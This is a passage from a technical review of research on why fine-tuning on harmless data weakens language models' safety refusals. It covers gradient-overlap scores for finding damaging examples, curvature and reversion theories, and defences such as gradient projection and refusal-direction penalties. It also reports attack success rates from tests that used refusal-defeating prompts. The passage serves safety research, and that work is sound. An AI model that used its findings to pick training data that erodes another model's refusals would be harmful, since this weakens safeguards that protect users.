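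For each scoring method, Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest- to lowest-scoring, and fine-tuned a model on each group. The table gives the highest- and lowest-scoring groups' attack success rates on CategoricalHarmfulQA, another set of harmful requests. The SQSD results use the BeaverTails danger direction. For comparison, a reward model rated the safety of each training example from its text alone.

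| Model and data | Gradient, highest | Gradient, lowest | Reward model, highest risk | Reward model, lowest risk | SQSD, highest | SQSD, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Dolly | 3.5% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 5.5% | 71.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 2.4% | 5.8% | 50.7% | 6.9% | 50.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 56.6% | 16.9% | 67.6% | 20.2% | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 33.1% | 26.7% | 70.2% | 15.8% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
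| Llama 2, Dolly | 22.4% | 11.8% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 5.3% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 0.4% | 30.0% | 0.2% |

The two-anchor gradient score failed on Qwen3, where its top group did the least damage of all five groups on both datasets. Even on Llama-2, the model He and colleagues used to develop the score, it separated the groups only on Dolly. He and colleagues tested only the top 100 examples, so larger groups may have diluted the effect.

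SQSD was much more reliable. Across two danger directions, three models and two datasets, the attack success rate fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest in 10 of 12 cases. But the reward model also did well, with an average gap of 43.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. SQSD's average gap was 55.3 points with the BeaverTails direction and only 44.5 with the Aegis direction. Much of what SQSD detects may therefore be visible in the text, such as answers on mildly risky subjects. That would also explain why scores computed with one model worked on others. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to rank Dolly examples for a 32-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate fell from 28.9% for the top group to 2.0% for the bottom.

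These results don't show that scores from the starting weights can predict damage, because Wang and colleagues computed the gradients for the danger part of SQSD at late checkpoints from an earlier run on harmless data. For Qwen3, the checkpoint was step 5,850 of 6,250. When they used less sensitive weights on Dolly, the rate for the top group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. This suggests that a score's accuracy depends heavily on when in training it is computed.

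They usually chose the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes switched to another when its scores didn't predict damage consistently. Choosing checkpoints partly by how well the method performed probably makes the results look more reliable than they would be on a new dataset.

Normalisation was also essential. Without it, the gap between the extreme groups for Qwen3 on Dolly shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points, and answers in the top group averaged only 12 tokens. Wang and colleagues traced this bias towards short answers to high losses on two tokens, the first and the end-of-response marker, to which the model gives a low probability so early. In long answers, averaging over many more tokens dilutes these losses.

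However, short answers weren't especially harmful. When the researchers grouped Dolly examples by length, fine-tuning on the group with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, led to an attack success rate of 1.8%, the lowest of the five groups. Guan and colleagues found severe damage from similarly short answers in Llama-2, so the effect of length seems to depend on the model or training settings.

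### How curvature could bend a harmless path

Harmless training could also weaken refusals even if its first step has no overlap with the directions in weight space that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path of the weights towards those directions.

They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal responses, and assume that the chat model is already optimal by this measure. A small weight change Δθ then reduces safety by about

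$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix *F* describes how strongly the model's output probabilities change when the weights move slightly in each direction. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 0.01, moving the first by 0.1 shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount shifts it by about 0.00005.

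The argument has four steps:

1. Only a small number of directions have large Fisher values. Together they form the sensitive subspace, and moving in other directions does little damage.
2. The fine-tuning gradient *g* starts almost at right angles to this subspace. That would be expected by chance, since a random direction in a space of seven billion weights has on average only one 70-millionth of its squared length in a given 100-dimensional subspace.
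3. The gradient changes as the weights move. Let *t* be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. For small *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg$$

4. Even if *g* has no component in the sensitive subspace, *Hg* can have one. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. It makes the drift into the subspace grow with *t*². The damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with *t*⁴.

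In a simple example, two weights, *a* and *b*, both start at 0, and refusals depend only on *b*. The fine-tuning loss is −*a* − 0.2*ab*. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only *a*. Once *a* is positive, raising *b* also lowers the loss. After a short training time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *b* is about 0.1*t*². If the damage to refusals is 5*b*², it is about 0.05 at *t* = 1 and 0.8 at *t* = 2, so doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large.

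If the first step does overlap with the sensitive subspace, the drift begins immediately and at first grows in proportion to *t*. In the example, if *b* also receives an initial push of 0.05, its value is about 0.05*t* + 0.1*t*², and the curvature term exceeds the initial push's term after *t* = 0.5. An overlap score could therefore predict early damage well but become less accurate as training continues. Nobody has measured when this crossover occurs in a language model.

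### What Springer and colleagues prove and measure

Under the theory's assumptions, the damage grows at least with the square of how far the weights move in the sensitive subspace, provided the movement is small, and the drift grows with *t*² once curvature coupling outweighs any initial overlap.

The proof of the combined *t*⁴ law has a gap. The formula for damage leaves out terms of order Δθ³, and because Δθ grows in proportion to *t*, the error can be of order *t*³. When *t* is small, this error can be larger than the predicted damage. At *t* = 0.1, for instance, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001. The law needs a further condition to keep the error small. Springer and colleagues also extend the law to the case where the sensitive subspace rotates during training, but only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

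The assumption that the chat model is optimal is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on overlap scores. At an optimum, the average gradient on ideal responses is zero, so a perfectly representative safe anchor would provide no gradient to compare against. Yet He and colleagues found the safe anchor essential. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption, but it still implies that, to first order, no small weight change could make the model safer.

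Their experiments tested two parts of the theory. To check that sensitivity is concentrated, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses and compressed the gradients for each weight matrix into 4,096 numbers. The largest Fisher values were far larger than the rest. But with only 100 gradients, at most 100 of the 4,096 Fisher values can be non-zero, so some concentration was inevitable. Only the steep decline within those 100 values supports the theory.

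They then measured how much each model's total weight change lay in the sensitive directions:

$$\text{overlap} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

Here Δ*w* is the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, written as one long vector, and *R* compresses it to 4,096 numbers. Unlike a gradient overlap score, this measure requires a complete training run. It also depends on the size of the update, because doubling Δ*w* quadruples the overlap.

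The table shows a Gemini model's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful the fine-tuned models' responses to AdvBench were. The gradient-matched Alpaca examples are the 100 that He and colleagues selected using Llama-2.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
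| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 gradient-matched Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap measure separated the bad advice and openly harmful answers from most of the harmless data. The gradient-matched Alpaca examples, the dataset most relevant to gradient overlap scores, were among the most damaging, but the measure did not clearly separate them from the other harmless datasets. GSM8K also did a lot of damage to Qwen3 despite its low overlap. The measure therefore mainly distinguished harmful from harmless content.

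Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of Alpaca's examples may explain this failure. Under LoRA, the measure did not clearly track harm for any kind of data. They suggest LoRA changes a model's main weight directions in ways that make the original Fisher matrix less relevant.

The ratings also contradict the claim that fine-tuning inevitably damages safety. Llama's rating was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on SAMSum or GSM8K. The theory makes damage inevitable only if curvature coupling is present, and Springer and colleagues didn't compute the coupling because they thought it would take too much computation. It may take less than they suggest. *Hg* is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction, so a researcher can estimate it from two gradients, one at the starting weights and one a small step away, without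 building *H*.

Wang and colleagues' curves provide some indirect evidence about curvature coupling, which predicts that drift starts slowly and accelerates. Their models drifted fastest at the beginning and then slowed. The late collapse in safety resembles *t*⁴ growth, but the drift behind it doesn't resemble *t*². Their danger directions aren't the Fisher subspace, so drift could still have accelerated unseen in that subspace, but the results can be explained without it.

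### Reversion to earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals by undoing recent training in general. Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity. They argue that later fine-tuning quickly pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour because the model learned from far more data in pre-training than in safety training. Bach and colleagues found that large-gradient examples moved Llama's outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model, which fits this account.

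Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, looked for this pull in a model's activations. They defined a reversion direction that points back towards the state produced by large early training phases, and compared it with the changes from harmless fine-tuning. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Much of the later alignment was therefore present after the first update, which may help explain why scores computed at the starting weights can work. But at step 20, about 58% of the squared length of the change still lay in other directions.

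All 24 measured cosines were above the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because activation changes in a language model tend to concentrate in a few directions and would often align better than random vectors do. Stronger evidence is that blocking movement along the reversion direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in performance on the new task.

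Poppi and Lukas conclude that the direction helps cause early reversion in their setup, but they don't claim that it is the only safety direction. By step 100, blocking had changed the cosine from 0.65 to −0.21, so it had pushed the model somewhat away from its earlier state instead of just holding it still, and that extra push could explain some of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't show that high-overlap examples cause damage through this direction. Showing that would require applying the same block to training on high- and low-scoring examples.

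Huang and colleagues derive a pull of their own from the training formula. In the simplest case, where pushing a token's logit affects only that same token, the change in the probability *p* of a safe response is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(\pi^+-\pi^-)\cdot q \;-\; (\pi^+-\pi^-)\cdot \pi\big]$$

Here *q* is the training target and π is the model's prediction for the training request. π⁺ and π⁻ are its predictions for the harmful test request, given that the full response will be safe (π⁺) or unsafe (π⁻). Huang and colleagues call the part that contains *q* the driving force, and the part that contains π, including its minus sign, the rebound force.

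If the training request is also the harmful test request, the rebound force pushes against the model's current behavior. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and has four equally likely compliant openings. The rebound force is −0.875 if every refusal starts with the same token, but only −0.2 if refusals are split evenly among four openings. Each training step lowers a token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so a single dominant opening is lowered most. This could make the stock refusals of many chat models fragile. The effect doesn't require any trace of pre-training, since the formula contains only the model's current predictions.

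But ordinary fine-tuning uses harmless requests, for which the rebound force can favour refusal. In the earlier three-token illustration, the model predicts "Sure" or "1." after the harmless request, much as it would when complying with a harmful one. The rebound force is +0.47, and training on an answer that starts with "1." gives a driving force of −0.50. The net force is −0.03, a small push against refusals that comes from the training data. So when harmless training weakens safety, we can't assume that rebound is the cause.

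To test their theory, Huang and colleagues gave base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B a short warm-up on Alpaca, trained them on safe responses, and then trained them on either harmful answers or Alpaca. Models whose safe responses had followed a fixed template lost safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when both were equally safe before the final stage.

Huang and colleagues treat Alpaca as unrelated to safety, so training on it should isolate the rebound force. But the models had already seen Alpaca during the warm-up, so returning to it may also have revived what they learned then. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn a dataset faster if they previously trained on it for longer, even when their measured behaviour has returned to its earlier level. They describe their results as consistent with the theory because they couldn't measure the two forces directly.

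### Telling harm from reversion

Pre-trained models often answer harmful requests, so reversion to the pre-trained state would also move a model towards harm. This makes reversion hard to distinguish from drift towards harm, but the two explanations predict different results in some experiments.

| Experiment | If the drift is specific to harm | If it is a general return |
|---|---|---|
| Test other habits from chat training | They mostly survive | They fade along with refusals |
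| Remove from the danger direction whatever it shares with the direction back to the pre-trained model | Drift along the rest continues | Little drift remains |
| Fine-tune on harmless data after teaching a safe model to be harmful | It stays harmful | It becomes safer |
| Replace the harmful anchor with a pre-trained model's answers to harmless requests | The score finds few damaging examples | The score still finds many |

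Some evidence suggests that the kind of selection that protects refusals can also protect unrelated skills. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3 on several datasets in turn, learning new tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Selecting examples with medium-sized gradients cut that loss to 4.3 points. Maths accuracy fell by 32.5 points after ordinary training on medical questions, but by only 2.5 points with the selected examples. These results point to general forgetting, but not necessarily to a return to the pre-trained state, because the models had learned some of these skills during the same fine-tuning sequence.

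Huang and colleagues also found evidence of a general effect. They trained models to give misaligned answers and then trained them on benign answers, and most of the misalignment disappeared within a few steps. Recent training was easy to undo whether it had made the model safer or more harmful. But the benign answers may have taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated harmless data would have the same effect.

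## Interventions: changing the overlap, the refusal direction or the late layers

Interventions can bring us closer to knowing which of fine-tuning's many changes weakened a model's refusals, which measurements alone can't establish. Researchers have fine-tuned models on data that has low overlap with harmful data, copied activations from intact models into damaged ones, and limited movement along the refusal direction during training. Low overlap doesn't keep a model safe, and limiting movement along the refusal direction often protects refusals. But no experiment has yet shown that high-overlap data weakens refusals through changes along that direction.

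### Fine-tuning on low-overlap data

Guo and colleagues tested whether harmless data has to resemble harmful data to weaken refusals. They used the released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions they had trained further, one on 256 refusals and the other on about 10,000. They ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients to that of openly harmful answers, and separately by Guan and colleagues' selection method. They then trained each of the three models on the 100 lowest-ranked examples or on 100 random ones. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI.

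| Extra safety training | Random | Lowest similarity to harmful data | Lowest by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

They conclude that gradient conflict, their term for harmless data working against safety, affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. They also describe the damage from low-ranked, random and high-ranked examples as comparable, but give no figures for the high-ranked ones. "Comparable" also understates the effect of the first ranking, which lowered the rate by 9 to 29 percentage points.

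The smaller differences may be noise. The results come from two random seeds, and elsewhere the paper gives rates of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% for what appears to be the same training on random examples. These differ from the table's figures by up to 4 points. So the case where the low-ranked examples did 7 points more damage than random ones is weak evidence that the second ranking failed.

Neither ranking is a good test of whether overlap is necessary. The first ranking used only a harmful anchor, and He et al. had already found that the lowest-scoring examples in such a ranking do severe damage. In the three-token illustration, the answer with negative overlap also displaced the refusal more than the one with positive overlap. A ranking with two anchors would have come closer to measuring pressure against refusals.

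The second ranking orders examples by gradient size and doesn't compare them with harmful data. Its lowest-ranked examples have small gradients, which could point in any direction.

Guo and colleagues also updated all the weights at a high learning rate, and training on 100 random examples lowered the MMLU score of the most safety-trained version from 63.1% to 47.2%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training that does this much damage could weaken refusals in several ways, regardless of the overlap. With LoRA, 100 examples led to attack success rates of only 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% in the three versions. The researchers don't report LoRA results for low-ranked examples, although the choice of data might matter more with LoRA.

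The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that harsh training on harmless examples can make a model answer more than half of harmful requests, even when the examples' gradients are unlike those of harmful answers.

### Sharper gradients in the last layer

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly teaches late layers to route signs of harm to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing. Their first evidence comes from an estimate of the Fisher information. For each weight matrix *b*, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of each of 100 refusals, and averaged the products:

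$$\hat F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, called sharpness, indicates how much the refusals' probabilities change after a small step in the most sensitive direction. In the released model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals therefore seem to be sensitive to fewer directions.

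Safety training on 10,000 examples reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix, the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block. In a model trained on science questions instead of refusals, sharpness on those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

This sharpening could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. If a model either refuses, with probability *p*, or complies, the gradient of log *p* with respect to the gap between the two logits is 1 − *p*. The estimate above squares this gradient, so a fall in *p* from 0.97 to 0.90 would raise the square from 0.0009 to 0.01, or about elevenfold. The hundredfold drop after safety training has a similar explanation, since the researchers measured it on requests from the safety-training set,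 which the model had already learned to refuse.

This doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose in the last one, so the location of the changes may still be informative. But the measurements were taken only before and after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the sharpening came before the loss of refusals.

### What a final-layer patch can show

As a second line of evidence, Guo and colleagues compared token scores inside the model and found that compliance scores overtook refusal scores after benign fine-tuning. They obtained the scores with the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after an earlier layer and applies the step that normally converts the final layer's output into token scores. Their margin is the highest score among a set of refusal words minus the highest among a set of compliance words, so a positive margin favours refusal.

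They then copied activations from the safety-trained model into its fine-tuned copy while both processed the same harmful request. The copy replaced the residual stream vector after one layer, at the position where the response begins. They measured the effect as

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}$$

where *m* is the average margin at the output. If the damaged model's margin were −4, the intact model's 6 and the patched model's 5.7, the effect would be 0.97. The measured effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Copying the damaged model's final-layer activation into the intact model made its margin negative. The researchers conclude that computation in the final layer is the dominant cause of the change in behaviour.

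The final-layer result, however, is close to guaranteed. After the last layer, the model only normalises that layer's output vector and converts it into token scores, so copying the vector transfers nearly everything that determines the next token, wherever in the network the damage occurred.

The increase with depth is more informative, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning damaged the later layers. If only the middle layers were damaged, a patch just after them might be expected to restore most of the margin. But the patch covers a single token position, and later layers also read from the request's other positions, which remain damaged and could undo part of an earlier patch.

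A better test would be to put the intact model's last few layers into the damaged model, then do the same with an equal number of middle layers. This would show where the damaging changes are, but not whether high-overlap examples are especially likely to cause them.

### How easily refusals return

If fine-tuning disrupts only the last step before a refusal, refusals should be easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples had weakened refusals in the Llama and Qwen models, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero in both. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

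A model that refuses everything would also score zero, and the researchers don't report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. They checked general ability with multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers and could miss such refusals. Most scores barely changed, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66.5% to 55.8% in one Llama model and from 78.6% to 65.5% in one Qwen model.

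Starting the response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered the attack success rate, without any further training. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version trained on 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's internal representations of safety survived.

But Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2 can continue a refusal without any safety training. The prefix result shows that the opening strongly affects the rest of the response, but it is weak evidence of what remains inside the model. The internal signals of harm that other researchers measured are better evidence of that.

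Results on other safety tests look more like a return to the released model's behavior. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the released Llama model resisted 44.8% of attacks. Training on 10,000 refusals raised this to 90.5%, and then fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. On HEx-PHI, however, the same fine-tuning left the safety-trained model far less safe than the released one. Undoing the added safety training would therefore explain the damage on StrongREJECT but not on HEx-PHI.

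### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

Researchers can also change the overlap directly while a model trains. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare two gradients at every step, one from a batch of the user's data and one from a batch of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step on the user's data would raise the loss on the safety examples. The method then removes the conflicting component:

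$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

If the user's gradient is (3, −4) and the safety gradient is (0, 2), their inner product is −8, and removing the part of the user's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient leaves (3, 0). The method then adds the safety gradient, so every step also trains on safety. The safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on 100 harmful requests.

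Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary fine-tuning, an average of 49.4% of the responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 4.0% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on this simple review task was only slightly lower with SafeGrad, at 93.7% compared with 94.3%.

These results provide little evidence about harmless data. When the training set contained no harmful examples, the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02, so on average there was no conflict to remove. It fell to −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Even with a near-zero average, some harmless examples could have strongly negative cosines, and overlap scores are meant to find those examples.

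The projection may also explain only part of the protection. A simpler method that mixed the same number of safety examples into the training data gave an average harmful score of 22.8%. Besides the projection, SafeGrad differs from this method in using a different safety loss and training on a full safety batch at every step. None of the baselines in the main comparison removes an equally large component in a random direction, which would test whether the safety gradient's direction matters.

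SafeGrad uses the KL divergence between the current and original models as a loss. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. SafeGrad therefore has nothing to project out on the first step, the step that overlap scores describe. It can correct the model only after the model's predictions have begun to change.

### Constraining the refusal projection

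Other methods restrain activations instead of gradients. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* re-estimated the refusal direction during LoRA training on about 6,700 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca examples. The direction rotated away from its starting position in all three models tested, and it rotated fastest in the first of ten passes over the data.

The researchers, Du and colleagues, then added a penalty to the loss. For every response token and every layer, it measures how far the projection onto the original refusal direction has moved from its starting value:

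$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|\,r_l\cdot h_{l,j} - r_l\cdot h^{0}_{l,j}\right|$$

Here $r_l$ is the refusal direction in layer $l$, and $h_{l,j}$ and $h^0_{l,j}$ are the current and original activations at response token $j$. The penalty was either light and applied throughout training, or strong and applied only at the start. The table gives average attack success rates, with accuracy on reasoning problems in parentheses. Responses were judged by keyword matching, and four of the six safety tests used prompts designed to defeat refusals.

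| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% (41.6%) | 5.7% (73.6%) | 18.9% (63.4%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% (66.0%) | 71.3% (76.6%) | 69.1% (75.0%) |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% (66.2%) | 62.7% (76.4%) | 36.3% (74.8%) |
| Strong penalty at first | 20.5% (66.4%) | 37.9% (77.0%) | 33.5% (75.6%) |
| Strong penalty at first, with safety data | 12.9% (67.0%) | 9.2% (76.2%) | 17.6% (76.0%) |

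These results are encouraging because the models still learned the reasoning task. The penalty also helped without safety examples, although the light version made little difference in Llama 3. Adding 1,000 safety examples without the penalty lowered Llama 2's rate to 35.3%, so the penalty added substantially to the effect of the safety examples.

It is less clear that the refusal direction was responsible. The main experiments include no penalty on a random direction, and the strong penalty greatly slowed learning while it was applied. Much of the protection lasted even after the model trained for the usual ten passes without the penalty. This resembles the effect of learning-rate warm-up in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which protected refusals without targeting any direction. A strong penalty on an unrelated direction might also have protected refusals during the damaging early steps.

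In the same study, applying the light penalty only to the last layer led to attack success rates of 48.3%, 69.7% and 46.1% in the three models, each higher than when the penalty was applied to all layers. This suggests that the damage may not be confined to the last layer. However, the full penalty was also much stronger overall, because it adds up terms from every layer.

### Keeping edits out of the refusal subspace

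*RefusalGuard* protects several refusal directions. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations in selected layers, a technique called representation fine-tuning, or ReFT. Before training, Asif and Amiri estimate a refusal subspace in each of these layers. During training, they penalize each edit in proportion to the squared length of its component in that subspace, so edits at right angles to the subspace are not penalized.

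To measure the damage the penalty is meant to prevent, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Over 1,000 steps without the penalty, the activations' component in the refusal subspace shrank to 68% of its original length, and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. With the penalty, the component kept 90% of its length and the rate reached 12%. Drift was greatest in layer 16 of the 32-layer model and smaller in layer 24, so this result doesn't support the idea that damage is confined to the last layers.

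Strengthening the penalty lowered the attack success rate from 27% at a strength of 0.01 to 12% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.5. It also lowered an overall score for ordinary tasks, from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 at 0.1 and 0.749 at 0.5. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than a comparison with LoRA. But a stronger penalty could also protect refusals by limiting how much the model learns from the harmful examples.

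RefusalGuard also worked with harmless data. After Llama was trained on GSM8K, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 36.0% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, and its maths accuracy was 81.0% and 79.3% respectively. Training on medical questions gave attack success rates of 35.0% and 4.0%, with a loss of 1.7 points in accuracy. RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in adding a penalty and in editing activations instead of training weights, so a comparison with ReFT without the penalty would be needed to isolate the penalty's effect.

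The loss of accuracy was larger after the harmful training. Llama scored 67.0% on GSM8K with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA, and the gap was about as large in four other models. It is unclear why protecting refusals from ten harmful examples should lower the maths score by nine points. The penalty may affect more than refusals, or the edits themselves may interfere with other abilities. The study did not test a penalty on a random subspace of the same size, which could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

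### A safety penalty during reasoning training

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA on 10,000 harmless examples, mostly maths and code, that teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Their safety direction is the average activation after a refusal minus the average after a compliant answer to the same harmful request, so it is roughly the compliance direction reversed. The penalty is the squared movement of the activations along this direction on the training examples, averaged over selected layers.

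The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that the models answered harmfully. It also gives their accuracy on SafetyBench (a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

| Model and training | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% |
| 3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% |
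| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% |

The penalty brought harmful answers back to about their original level, but GPQA scores were 2.7 and 4.4 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning had improved reasoning only slightly, if at all, so the experiment can't show how well the penalty preserves large gains.

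A bigger concern is that much of the improvement came from the models using the new answer format, with written reasoning, less often. After ordinary training, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning for 46% of the harmful requests and the 7B model for 60%. About 40% of those responses were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the others. In the 7B model, the penalty cut the share with written reasoning to 18% but left the harm rate among those responses at 42%.

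The 3B model, by contrast, wrote out its reasoning every time. Zhu and colleagues counted 270 of its 300 responses as refusals, but 181 of these were repetitive loops, and 56 of the loops contained some harmful content. The judge received only the text after the reasoning, so a response that never finished reasoning could count as a refusal. The looping therefore accounts for at least part of the model's low harm rate.

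The link between movement along the safety direction and harm is also inconsistent. Penalising layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model removed the average movement there but lowered the rate of harmful answers only to 18.7%. Movement continued in later layers, so the researchers extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, which lowered the rate to the 10.0% in the table. Yet penalising only layers 20 and 21 lowered it to 14.3%, a better result than penalising layers 20 to 26, even though the average movement in the later layers was greater.

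Changing the penalty's strength gave similarly uneven results. In the 3B model, harmful answers made up 7.7% of responses at a strength of 0.01, 18.0% at 0.1 and 10.0% at 0.5. These differences are about as large as the penalty's whole effect, and each result comes from a single training run. The experiment had no random-direction control, so penalizing an unrelated direction might produce improvements of the same size.

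Zhu and colleagues also report that responses became most harmful for the requests whose activations moved furthest from safety, with correlations of 0.48 in the 3B model and 0.28 in the 7B. But they don't say which model's harm score they subtracted from the other's. If they subtracted the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's, a positive correlation would instead mean that movement towards refusal accompanied more harm.

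The same reasoning data didn't weaken refusals in a larger, 14B Qwen model or in two models from other families. The 14B model almost never wrote out its reasoning in the new format, which suggests that, in this setting, harmless data may weaken refusals partly by teaching the model a new way to begin its answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether high-overlap data still does more damage than other data when it can't change the refusal component. An experimenter could take the 100 examples with the highest two-anchor scores and 100 random ones, and train on each set under three conditions: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with updates blocked along the refusal direction, and fine-tuning with updates blocked along a control direction.

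Penalties are a poor tool for this, because their strength is hard to match across directions. An exact block is possible for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If an optimiser step would change such a matrix by ΔW, the experimenter would apply

$$\Delta W' = (I - r\,r^\top)\,\Delta W$$

instead, where *r* is the unit refusal direction. This prevents the matrix from changing how it writes along *r* and leaves the rest of the step intact. With Adam, the block has to act on the optimiser's final step, since Adam would distort a gradient projected beforehand.

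The control direction can't be purely random. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would account for only about 0.02% of an update's squared length on average. If the refusal direction accounted for 1%, blocking it would remove about 40 times as much of the training, so a difference in safety would prove little. The control should be at right angles to *r* and account for the same share of the update in an unblocked run, and several such controls would be better than one.

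The invented attack success rates below show how to read the results.

| | No block | Control block | Refusal block |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-overlap data | 65% | 60% | 20% |
| Random data | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Difference | 50 points | 45 points | 10 points |

The difference between the two kinds of data matters most, because it is what the overlap score predicts. Here the control block reduces it by 5 points and the refusal block by 40. The extra 35 points, or 70% of the original difference, would depend specifically on the refusal direction. If the refusal block had left the difference at 45 points, the difference would have to come mainly from something else, such as answer format. All the models would also have to learn their training examples equally well, or the comparison would partly measure how much each block slowed learning.

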